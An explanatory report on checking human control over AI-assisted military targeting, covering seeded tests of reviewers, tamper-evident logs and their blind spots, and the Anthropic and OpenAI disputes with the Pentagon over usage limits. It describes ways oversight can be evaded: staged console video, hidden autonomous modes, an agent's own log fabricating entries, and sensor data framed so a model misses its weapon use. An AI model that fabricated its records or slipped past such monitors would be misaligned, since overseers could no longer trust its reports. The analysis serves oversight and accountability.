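A seeded test avoids this problem because the testers know the right answer in advance. They might take a file on a building that analysts have firmly identified as a clinic, give it the label and supporting data of a command post, and put it in the queue to see whether the reviewer rejects it.

Airports already test their screeners this way. Their X-ray machines can insert an image of a gun into the scan of a real passenger's bag and afterwards display a message that it was a test. The airport can then measure what share of the inserted guns each screener finds. This would be hard to measure with real guns because there are so few.

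The more errors are planted in a test, the more precisely it can limit the reviewer's likely miss rate. Suppose a reviewer catches all 60 planted errors. Someone who misses 5% of errors would have only about a 4.6% chance (0.95^60) of doing this, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the reviewer's true miss rate is below about 5%. After a perfect score, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of planted errors, so lowering it to 1% would take about 300 errors. This rule is less accurate for small numbers. With ten planted errors, the actual limit is about 26%.

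An imperfect score is also informative. The careful reviewer, who catches 60% of errors, would find about 36 of the 60 planted errors, which puts the true miss rate between roughly 28% and 53%. The random reviewer would find about five. Sixty planted errors are easily enough to distinguish two reviewers with identical override rates.

Testers must also count how many good nominations the reviewer rejects, because someone who rejects everything would catch all 60 errors. The errors have to differ, because sixty clinics mislabelled in the same way would mostly test whether the reviewer knows about one trick, and the 5% limit would apply only to that trick.

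### Keeping the test safe and realistic

Missing a fictitious gun in an airport screening test does no harm, but if an officer approves a planted clinic as a target, the army must be certain that no missile follows. It could attach a hidden marker that makes the launch system refuse the target, but then one software fault could destroy a real clinic. The safest method is to run the test on a separate copy of the system with no connection to any weapon, using recorded data from earlier shifts. Testers should also keep the planted files out of the shared databases. The Minab school reportedly stayed on a target list for years because of an outdated record, and a forgotten test file could keep a clinic on one in the same way.

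Disconnecting the screen makes the test safer but somewhat less realistic, because officers who know about it may try harder, as people do in examinations, or take the test less seriously. As a compromise for planned strikes, officers can review targets hours or days ahead at workstations that never connect directly to weapons, and a separate team can remove the planted files before anyone assigns a missile. This approach should not be used when a strike can follow approval within minutes.

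Planting many errors also makes them easier to find. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for objects in cluttered pictures. People missed the object 7% of the time when half of the pictures contained it, and 30% of the time when only 1% did. A test with 60 errors among 300 nominations could therefore overstate how many errors a reviewer would catch when the software is usually right. To keep errors at 1%, the testers would have to spread the 60 over 6,000 nominations, or 25 of the invented army's shifts. An army at war may not want to use that much of its officers' time, but it could pool results from a whole unit and learn less about each individual.

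Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors. If testers always use old photographs, or always send the files just after lunch, officers will catch the planted errors but miss real ones. A team outside the unit should therefore design the errors and keep changing them, ideally basing them on mistakes the software has made. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that the behaviour of trained AI models is not reliably predictable in conditions unlike those of their training, so the software may still make a serious error that no tester thought to plant.

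Testers should also put some errors into the raw data, because a test that alters only the final label would miss cases where the screen hides the evidence of a mistake. Davidovic imagines an AI agent that receives a radar reading of 45 miles per hour and a camera reading of 38, and decides that both come from the same vehicle. If there are really two vehicles, an officer who sees only one symbol has no reason to object. If every officer misses the errors in the raw data, the army should fix the screen before blaming the officers.

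A reviewer must also weigh expected harm to civilians, not just catch factual errors. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) points out that militaries are bringing AI into decisions about both whom to target and how to weigh that harm. Testers could plant a case in which the target is a genuine command post but 40 civilians are sheltering in the basement. Competent lawyers may disagree about the right answer, so the test should use only cases where a panel has agreed on the answer beforehand.

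Testing reviewers with planted files would have been little use in Minab if the test had covered only the analysts, because at least one of them reportedly noticed the problem. If CNN's sources are right, commanders bypassed the warnings, so the test should have given them planted files with "out of date" alerts, preferably while someone was pressing them for more targets.

### When the measures become targets

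Officers and commanders will adapt to whatever the army counts. If it expects an override rate between 5% and 10%, a busy officer can reject every fifteenth file, for a rate of 6.7%, without protecting anyone. An officer whose promotion depends on seeded tests may reject anything slightly unusual, which could leave real missile launchers free to fire.

The seeded test is harder to cheat than the others because the easiest way to catch varied, unannounced errors without rejecting good targets is to read the files. Armies should still avoid tying rewards to any single number. Comparing the measures also helps. If an officer's review times fall by half but their seeded-test score stays the same, they have probably just become faster. If the times stay the same but the score drops, the officer may be tired or bored, which the time log alone would not show.

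### The comparison with people working alone

People also make terrible mistakes without AI, so a ministry's finding that its reviewers miss, say, 40% of the software's errors may be less damning than it sounds. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes commanding a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to enemy movement in the same place. He authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions between the sources might have changed the outcome, though he strongly opposes letting a machine make the decision.

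Albergotti makes a similar argument about Minab, where an internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have revealed the school. If so, software that checked the old target list might have saved the children. A fair audit would therefore test whether people with the software make fewer wrong decisions than people without it.

An army could test whether its reviewers exercise judgement by comparing how officers alone, the software alone, and officers using the software perform on the same recorded cases. The results for officers using the software matter most, and they can be worse than either of the others. Holbrook's participants did better on their own than with a robot's advice, although the robot was designed to be useless.

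The US Air Force ran a related comparison in 2025, in an experiment called DASH 3 that tested several programs for managing air battles. It reported that 97% of the plans proposed by the best program were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans that people produced, which typically took them about 19 minutes. But these figures measure the quality of the plans, not whether an officer would notice the 3% that were bad, and people may well check less carefully when the software is nearly always right.

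Error rates can also fall while more people die. Suppose that officers working without AI approve 200 targets in a week and 6% are wrong, which makes 12 mistaken strikes. With the software and the careful reviewer, they approve 922 targets and 4.3% are wrong, which makes about 40. The number of mistaken strikes has more than tripled, even though the error rate has fallen by more than a quarter. A government could reply that more strikes may end a war sooner, which may sometimes be true. It should publish the number of mistaken strikes along with the rate, so that others can judge the trade-off.

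These comparisons all depend on someone finding out afterwards which real strikes were mistakes. Staff cuts can prevent that work, and so can officials' fear of embarrassment. Cohen reported that by early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows a noteworthy strike, although one official said the separate investigation of Minab was meant to replace it. *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*, from Senator Kelly's office, quotes a senator as saying that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. One person could not investigate 13,000 strikes, and without such investigations the testers would not know which mistakes to plant.

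## How to record decisions so that they can be checked later

A log could settle disputes like the ones over the Kargu-2 and Lavender only if it contained the facts an inspector looks for and nobody could change it unnoticed after a strike went wrong. Cryptography works well for detecting changes, but it helps much less with strikes that nobody recorded, and it can't help establish what the officer was thinking.

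### What to record

Two US Senate bills introduced in 2026 would require records of this kind. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* calls for records of "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" that are good enough for a review after an engagement. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act* has similar wording and would also require records to name the accountable commander. But it defines that commander as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon, so every record in a campaign might name the same general. The bill also exempts systems that are not weapons, which would probably exclude a separate targeting platform such as Maven.

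Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) notes that the bills give little guidance on what information an armed force must keep to reconstruct an AI-assisted decision. The table lists information it could keep, and the last column gives one record from the invented army with 240 nominations in a shift. The record assumes that the army has added a second officer and adopted the seven testable rules, which include a three-minute minimum review, images less than 30 minutes old and approvals that expire after 20 minutes.

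| Field | What the system should store | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Name, rank, post and proof of identity | Major Lind, targeting officer; smart card and PIN |
| Commander | Who gave the operator authority, and in which order | Colonel Okoro; order 31, valid 06:00 to 14:00 |
| Recommendation | The target, the software's reason and its confidence | Nomination 118: lorry in a walled yard, "missile launcher", 81% |
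| Software | Versions of the program, model and settings | Program 4.2, model 17, settings file C |
| Screen | A copy of what appeared, the age and source of each item, and how long it was open | Image taken at 09:41:30, open 75 seconds; software's reason, 40 seconds; patrol report, 60 seconds |
| Time shown | When the nomination appeared | 10:02:05 |
| Time decided | When the operator approved or rejected it | 10:05:40 |
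| Order given | The decision and its limits | Approve; one missile; lapses at 10:25:40 |
| Power to intervene | What the operator could refuse or stop, and until when | Could refuse without permission; could divert the missile while in contact |
| Weapon's action | Launch, changes of course and impact | Launch 10:21:12; impact 10:24:50 at the approved position |
| Loss of contact | Each break in the link and its end | Lost at 10:23:30, not regained |

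Two inspectors with this record would agree that Major Lind followed the rules. The review lasted 215 seconds, the image was 24 minutes old at approval, and the launch came well before the approval lapsed. They could also see a weakness in the rules. The image was more than 43 minutes old when the missile hit, and for the last 80 seconds nobody could have diverted the missile if children had walked into the yard.

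Civilian designs already include many of these fields. *ANASSA* (2026), a design for AI that works with maps and other spatial data, records the approver's identity and role, the time, the decision, any changes and the evidence viewed. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) has a separate group of fields for human overrides. The military design in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) adds the prompts people gave the model and the outcome of the action.

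The field on the power to intervene is less common. Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that an ordinary log cannot show whether a person could have intervened, because it records what happened but not what authority the person held or how much time they had. An inspector who knew only that the missile launched at 10:21:12 could not work out that Lind then had just over two minutes to divert it.

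The version numbers help investigators find the cause of an error. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* found that Pentagon software policy only partly covers tracing a release back to its data and model. A team investigating a bad nomination might therefore be unable to tell whether someone had hacked the code, poisoned the training data or compromised the model. The confidence figures, compared with outcomes over many decisions, show whether officers can rely on them. If the software is right about only half the targets it marks "81%", officers should learn to ignore the number.

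The system should automatically record both approvals and rejections as they happen. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites research on organisations that had to keep records for accountability. Most people who noticed a change thought it was for the better, but some described colleagues falsifying records or adjusting their timing or content. An officer who fills in a form after learning that a strike killed civilians has a reason to do the same.

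### Hashes and chains

A *hash* is a short string that a computer calculates from a file of any length. SHA-256, a widely used method, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but if a single pixel of the saved screen changes, the hash is completely different. Nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash.

On the day of the strike, an army could therefore give an outsider the hash of Lind's record and keep the record secret. If the army produces the record a year later, the outsider can recalculate the hash and check that the two match. Nobody can feasibly work out the record from its hash unless the record is easy to guess. If the record contained only the word "approved" or "rejected", an enemy could hash both words and see which one matched, so engineers add a long random number to each record before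 hashing it.

If the record also includes a hash of the model file, an inspector can check whether the army used the model that its lawyers and testers had reviewed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes repeated checks of this kind for military systems, because retraining in the field can change a system after its legal review.

A *hash chain* protects a whole sequence of records. If r_i is record number i, H is the hash function and || means joining two pieces of data end to end, each link in the chain is

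h_i = H(h_{i-1} || r_i)

with an agreed starting value for h_0. Each link depends on its own record and, through the previous link, on every record before it.

A toy version shows what happens when someone alters a record. Suppose each record contains only the length of a review in seconds. The toy function multiplies the previous link by 7, adds the new record and keeps the last three digits. The starting value is 111. An officer spent 20 seconds reviewing the second nomination, and somebody later changes that record to 200.

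| Record | Original time | Original link | Altered time | New link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 215 | 992 | 215 | 992 |
| 2 | 20 | 964 | 200 | 144 |
| 3 | 190 | 938 | 190 | 198 |
| 4 | 204 | 770 | 204 | 590 |

Every link from the second onwards is different, although nobody touched records 3 and 4. In this toy version, a forger could repair the chain by changing record 3 to 930 seconds. With SHA-256, nobody knows how to find a substitute record that would repair the chain.

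But a forger who controls the whole log can recalculate every later link. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026), which uses a chain to record the actions of software that tests computer security by attacking it, therefore requires regular "anchoring" outside the system. The log's keeper might publish the latest link, have an outside party sign or time-stamp it, or put it in storage that nobody can overwrite. An outsider who had written down 770 would notice that the chain now ends in 590. The outside copy also reveals whether someone has cut off the last few records, which the chain alone can't show because a shortened chain is still consistent.

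If the army deposits a link only every evening, a commander has all day to rewrite the morning's records. Each link is only 32 bytes long, so depositing one every minute would use little bandwidth wherever the unit has a connection.

### Proving one record out of a million

To check a single strike in a chain, an inspector also needs all the later records to recalculate the final link. A *hash tree* avoids this. The computer hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. The army deposits the root with an outsider.

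With eight records, the army can prove that record 3 belongs to the set by handing over that record and three hashes: the hash of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. The inspector uses these to recalculate the root. Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof, so a set of a million needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A set covering the 13,000 targets that American forces struck in Iran would need 14 hashes. The Pentagon could prove that its record of one strike was authentic without revealing anything about the other strikes.

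Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website security certificates, uses such trees. A dishonest keeper could still maintain two trees and give different roots to different inspectors, so the inspectors have to compare the roots they received. *AIREP* (2026), a protocol for storing evidence about individual AI decisions, leaves this comparison to other systems.

### The glass box

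Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, worked out how a treaty body could use hashes to check human control without learning military secrets. They imagined a treaty that bans autonomous weapons, with narrow exceptions for defences such as missile interceptors, but allows remotely operated and semi-autonomous ones. The same drone could fall on either side of that line depending on its software, and armed forces would not let foreign inspectors read the software. So Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking each use of force afterwards:

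1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. It also stores codes for the operator and the accountable commander, perhaps from physical keys without which the weapon will not work.
2. The part of this data just before and during the commands to select and engage a target becomes the primary record. The state keeps it.
3. A "glass box" stores a hash of the primary record and the time of the command to engage. Unlike a black box, it has hardware and software that anyone may examine. The hash and time stamp together form a "use of force identifier".
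4. Another glass box, on the weapon, detects the shot and stores its time and a hash of the weapon's own data. Just after the engagement, the console's box sends it the identifier over the radio link.
5. Inspectors from the treaty body visit periodically, download the identifiers and check that the boxes work and are properly installed.
6. If there is enough evidence to suspect that an attack was autonomous, the treaty body asks the state for the primary record and checks it against the hash. The state can reveal the details selectively.

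The command can only have caused the shot if its time stamp is earlier than the shot's. If the weapon's box contains the identifier, the weapon must also have been in contact with that console at the time of the engagement.

Gubrud and Altmann thought that a thief who stole the treaty body's database would learn nothing useful. This seems slightly optimistic, because the time stamps would show how many attacks had been ordered from each console and when. The treaty body could reduce the risk by collecting identifiers only after some delay.

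A more serious problem is that the state builds the console, and the glass box hashes whatever the console sends it. A determined government could send it a staged video, but would have to do so before or during the attack, because the hash fixes the content at that moment. It could not fabricate a record of a careful operator after a scandal, which is probably the kind of cheating governments would find most tempting.

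The scheme also set a strict standard for commanders, who would need enough information to distinguish combatants from civilians "without relying on machine assessment". Major Lind, who judges a machine's nominations, might well fail that standard, though the independent patrol report would help. Someone would have to watch the recording and read the patrol report to detect the failure, because the boxes could not.

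### Altmann's case for checking afterwards

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence concluded that arms control for AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable". Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, partly agrees, because inspectors cannot establish in advance that a drone has no autonomous mode, and its owner could upload different software soon after an inspection. But he argues that checks after an attack can still provide "an adequate degree of certainty".

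Altmann would have the treaty body wait to check attacks until the data no longer matters to the fighting, which might take months but probably not much more than a year. The body would choose some attacks at random and others because they looked suspicious, such as when a drone reacted faster than a person could or a swarm split into more groups than the available operators could control. Before any treaty exists, states could voluntarily deposit their hashes with an intermediary they trust.

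If 5% of a state's attacks had no human command behind them, inspectors who examined 60 attacks at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of these. This assumes that they would recognise a bad record, but a well-staged video might fool them.

Altmann writes that armed forces already routinely record remotely controlled attacks, so they would mainly need to add the hashing software, the boxes and a way to read them. He sees a lack of political will as the main obstacle. But he also says that the scheme needs development and testing, and that researchers still have to study cheating systematically. His title is therefore a little stronger than his evidence, which shows that verification needs no new technology but not yet that it would catch a government that had spent years preparing to evade it.

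### A log that someone else writes

The glass box on the weapon is valuable because inspectors can compare its record with the console's. *Hearsay* (2026) describes a similar check for AI agents, using a ledger kept outside the software that runs the agent. The ledger logs every request to the AI model and every reply, chains the entries together and has a public service time-stamp the latest one. Auditors compare the ledger with the agent's own record in both directions to find missing entries and false ones that the agent's software created.

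*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports one such test, in which a hash chain kept by the agent's own software revealed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28. The chain worked correctly, but it protects a false entry from later changes just as well as a true one.

Zhao's main example is a firm that claims "a person approves every external email", much like the claim "a human approves every strike". An agent's chat window records that a user confirmed an email, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of granting permission for it. If the server's log is complete, that one email disproves the firm's claim. To support the claim, the firm would need evidence that no email went out unrecorded. If a log is missing, Zhao would call the claim undecidable and report the missing log as a separate record-keeping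 failure.

The invented army could apply this by having Lind's console record the review, a server run by another unit record the approval, and the launcher record the shot. The launcher's log is needed because a log of permissions does not show what happened next. *Faramesh* (2026), a system for authorising the actions of AI agents, acknowledges that its tamper evidence covers the authorisation but not the outcome. Nobody yet seems to require all this for drones. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) recommends tamper-evident logs for drones and notes that no equivalent of the traceability rules for vehicle software exists for them.

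### What a sound log cannot prove

A matching hash proves that the record existed when somebody deposited the hash and that nobody has changed the record since. *ARC* (2026) proposes such seals for robots' safety assessments and adds that they do not show whether the assessor was competent or the test valid. A hash also does not show how long before the deposit the record was written. A unit could prepare a hundred approvals on Monday and use them on Friday. To prevent this, the system could add to each record the latest random number from an outside body that publishes a new one every minute, since nobody could have known Friday's number on Monday.

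Hashes cannot prove that every engagement is in the log, but auditors can partly check this by comparing the log with weapons stocks. If a unit received 100 missiles, has 60 left and recorded 38 launches, it has to explain the other two. This works for expensive missiles with serial numbers, less well for machine-gun ammunition, and not at all if the ministry hides a whole batch from its auditors. Satellite images and witnesses may reveal strikes that the army left out, but not all of them.

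A log also cannot prove that the named person made the decision, or made it freely. Somebody else may have used Major Lind's card and PIN, which video of the console could help to detect. An order from Colonel Okoro at breakfast to stop rejecting targets would be harder to detect. The record shows only that Lind was formally allowed to refuse. Earlier records could show whether the army respected refusals, and an inspector could interview officers in private, but these checks will miss some pressure.

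Zhao also says that records cannot show what an approver understood. Seeded tests can measure how well Lind usually reviews nominations, but no test can establish afterwards whether she thought about nomination 118.

### Jammed links, lost weapons and other hard cases

Jamming can make an attack look suspicious even though an operator ordered it, because if the link fails after the order, the weapon's glass box never receives the identifier. The weapon should therefore keep its own chained log and upload it when contact returns. Blycha and colleagues describe a fictional search-and-rescue drone that works in a similar way. It checks each manoeuvre against limits fixed before launch and sends back the results when it reconnects. An order to stop would not reach it until then, but its authority would still run out at the preset limits. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to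 a later paper. Schiff's bill would bar an uncrewed weapon that loses contact from attacking targets that no operator has selected.

A missile or one-way drone destroys its own log when it hits. Altmann proposes that the weapon send its data to the control station before the attack, and that a computer there calculate both hashes, but he leaves the exact rules to future work. If the enemy jams the link, the data from the last part of the flight is lost. A crash-proof recorder might survive on a large missile, but it would be too heavy for a small drone, and in enemy territory the enemy would find it first. For many weapons there is no good remedy, and the record should state when the data ends.

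Gubrud and Altmann's primary record covers only the time around the final command. That suits a drone pilot who finds and attacks a target within minutes. For a planned strike, the important decision may have been made the day before, and the recording would show only somebody pressing a button. The system should therefore link the records of nomination, approval and launch by including the hash of each in the next. An inspector could then trace the strike back to the person who chose the target and the evidence they had, though that evidence might still have been out of date, as it was at Minab.

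A hidden autonomous mode is the hardest case to check. If a weapon fires without a command, its glass box will record a shot with no identifier. But a dishonest state could program the console to issue commands by itself while an operator sits in front of it, or have the operator press a key whenever a light comes on. Physical keys, video of the operator's hands and checks for implausibly fast attacks make this harder to hide, but none of them rules it out.

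Clock errors can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose an operator gives a command at 10:00:00 and the weapon fires four seconds later. If the console's clock is three seconds fast and the weapon's is two seconds slow, the logs will put the command at 10:00:03 and the shot at 10:00:02. Synchronising the clocks before each mission and checking them afterwards would help, although an enemy can jam or fake satellite time signals. It is better to make the weapon wait for the identifier before firing and record the identifier in its own log. Nobody can calculate the identifier before the command exists, so the order is clear even if both clocks are wrong.

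An enemy who captures a drone may extract its secret keys and use them to forge entries or impersonate the drone. The army should cancel the keys as soon as it knows of the loss. The cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey showed in the 1990s how a machine can replace its key after every entry and erase the old one, so that a captor cannot alter earlier entries undetected. Entries made after the capture cannot be trusted. A drawback of storing mission limits on board is that the captor may also be able to read them.

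Altmann calls the additional cost of his scheme negligible but gives no figures. A rough estimate supports him on storage. Five minutes of video from the screen and a camera, at five megabits per second each, takes 375 megabytes. The monitoring group Airwars counted 17,000 American and Israeli targets in Iran in 40 days, according to Just Security. Recording all of them would take about 6.4 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Storing rejected nominations and complete drone flights would take many times more, and classified storage is expensive, but an air force could afford it. Watching the recordings would cost more, because one person would need about 1,400 hours, or roughly eight months of full-time work, to see all 17,000 once.

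## What AI suppliers promise and what they can verify

Armed forces buy much of their AI from private companies, some of which make their own claims about human involvement. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both said publicly that the Pentagon could not use their models to run autonomous weapons. Anthropic's contract terms were firmer, but it had almost no way to check whether the Pentagon obeyed them. OpenAI says it can check, but the clause it published lets the Pentagon set most of the limit.

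### Anthropic's two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always barred "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth told the department to put an "any lawful use" provision in every AI services contract, so the demand also applied to Anthropic's competitors.

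Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), its chief executive accepted that the department, "not private companies", makes military decisions. He called partially autonomous weapons vital and thought fully autonomous ones might become so. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because today's models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them, an objection that better models could eventually remove. He objected to surveillance on principle. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

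The restriction on weapons applies only to fully autonomous ones, which Amodei described as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. Claude reportedly ranked targets inside the Maven Smart System during the war in Iran, which would not break the restriction if a person approved each strike, however briefly. The invented army's officer could also approve all 240 nominations from a list without breaking it. It is less clear whether the restriction covers a weapon with a supervisor on the loop, since that person is not "entirely" out of the loop.

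Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon's other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would bar it from defence work, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to it.

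Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The formal designation followed on March 3.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the four-page memorandum justifying the designation. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and claimed that the company had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, the arrangement would have been useless to a ship with 50 seconds to stop a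 missile. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

### Where the case stands

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in a separate court under each. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under the first law and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with the company.

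A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority held that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over the company's opinions on regulation (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

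The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude therefore still stands under one of the two laws. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

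The two courts also looked at different dangers. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has it. The government had largely dropped its claim to the contrary and argued instead that the company might secretly build its moral views into a model before delivering it. The appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. During a hearing in May, one of the judges in the majority called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But that worry applies to every supplier, and the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other models.

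### What OpenAI's contract adds

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's ban. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines", one of which is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract clause quoted in the announcement is weaker. It permits "all lawful purposes" and says that the AI "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

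The clause's effect depends mostly on its last condition. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass senior review, and its central requirement is that weapons "allow" appropriate levels of human *judgment*. It is unclear when that amounts to requiring human *control*. If the Pentagon approved a weapon that selects its own targets, it could argue that its policy requires no human control in that case. The clause would then not stop OpenAI's model from directing the weapon, even though the red line has no such exception.

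| Provision | Does it add a limit? | If the Pentagon changes its policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: no lethal autonomous warfare | Yes | The limit stays |
| OpenAI: no independent direction of autonomous weapons where human control is required | No, it repeats whatever law and policy require | The limit changes too |
| OpenAI: no taking over high-stakes decisions that require a human's approval | No, for the same reason | The limit changes too |
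| OpenAI: testing under Directive 3000.09, "dtd 25 January 2023" | No, the directive already required testing | The date may preserve the old duty |
| OpenAI: no deliberate tracking of Americans, including with purchased data | Probably, since Amodei says such purchases are legal | The limit stays, but covers only deliberate tracking |
| OpenAI: deployment only in the cloud | Yes | The limit stays |

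Repeating a policy in a contract makes a breach of the policy a breach of contract, which gives the supplier grounds to leave. But the customer here, the Pentagon, writes the policy. It could relax the limit on autonomous weapons by editing its own directive, without asking OpenAI or Congress.

OpenAI denies this, maintaining that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so its models must meet the present standards even if the government later lowers them. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) concluded in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that this appears to be wrong, based on the published language, Supreme Court precedent and a leading treatise on contract law. The wording on human control seems to support their conclusion, because that sentence just says "requires", and only the sentence about testing gives the directive's date. A clause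 that OpenAI has not published could still settle the matter.

On March 2, after talks with the Pentagon, OpenAI added language on surveillance that expressly covers "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The two sides could evidently agree on a limit that names a practice instead of pointing to a policy. They set no such limit for weapons, such as a requirement that a named officer approve every target the model proposes.

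### On the supplier's own servers

OpenAI runs its models for the Pentagon in the cloud and keeps control of what it calls its safety stack. The stack includes classifiers, which are programs that check for signs of forbidden use, and OpenAI can update them. The company says this will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed" and that engineers and safety researchers with security clearance will also be "in the loop".

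What OpenAI's servers could record is a better test of the safety layer than Amodei's opinion of it. Amodei called the layer "safety theater" in an internal memorandum that a news site published and the government later cited in court. He runs a competitor and wrote the memorandum within hours of losing the Pentagon's business, so his opinion is weak evidence.

Suppose the invented army used a cloud model to rank its 240 nominations. If the contract allowed it, the supplier could store every request and answer with the time. It could probably spot a request to steer a drone towards a vehicle. But the officer would review the nominations in the army's own program, so the supplier would not see which images the officer opened, how long each review took or whether the army then fired a missile. The supplier's logs could look the same if the army had connected the ranking directly to its launchers,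 with no officer reviewing the nominations.

OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the weapon itself, which its contract does not allow. But requiring cloud deployment rules out only some autonomous weapons. A drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio needs an onboard model. A launcher on a good network could take its targets from a data centre, and a delay of a few seconds would hardly matter to a missile with a ten-minute flight.

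The cleared staff might notice what the classifiers miss, particularly if they work beside the people using the model. But OpenAI does not say these staff approve individual uses, so they are not in the loop in the usual sense. Because they would also be bound by secrecy, an engineer who saw the Pentagon cross a red line could tell cleared colleagues but not the public, to whom OpenAI made the promise.

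### On someone else's network

Anthropic could see much less. It supplied the Pentagon with Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security users, through other companies' platforms. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivery. A monitoring program gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the program cannot intervene. The court described Anthropic's usage policy as "a purely contractual limit".

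| Means of checking | On the supplier's servers | On a closed network or in another firm's software |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Requests and answers, if the contract lets staff read them | Nothing, unless the customer shares them |
| Classifiers | Can flag or block a request, and the supplier can update them | May still run, but the customer keeps the results |
| Cleared staff | Can examine flagged requests and question users | See what the customer or the other firm shows them |
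| Built-in refusals | Work, and the supplier can count them | Work, but the supplier may never hear of them |

A company in this position can still ask questions, but doing so caused trouble for Anthropic. One of its executives made a comment to a firm that supplies the Pentagon with operational software, apparently about Claude's use in a military operation. Michael's memorandum cited the comment as evidence of hostility. The court record does not show whether the executive was worried about ethics, legality or Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use, and the company took no known step to stop it. Suppliers will probably ask fewer questions if they conclude that asking can help get them blacklisted.

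Refusals are the only one of these safeguards built into the model itself, so a model trained to decline certain requests will keep declining them even on a disconnected network. But it has to recognise those requests. Targeting software might send it 40 sets of sensor readings to rank by similarity to a stored pattern, without mentioning a weapon. Even if the model recognised the task, it could not determine whether an officer would examine the list or a launcher would act on it.

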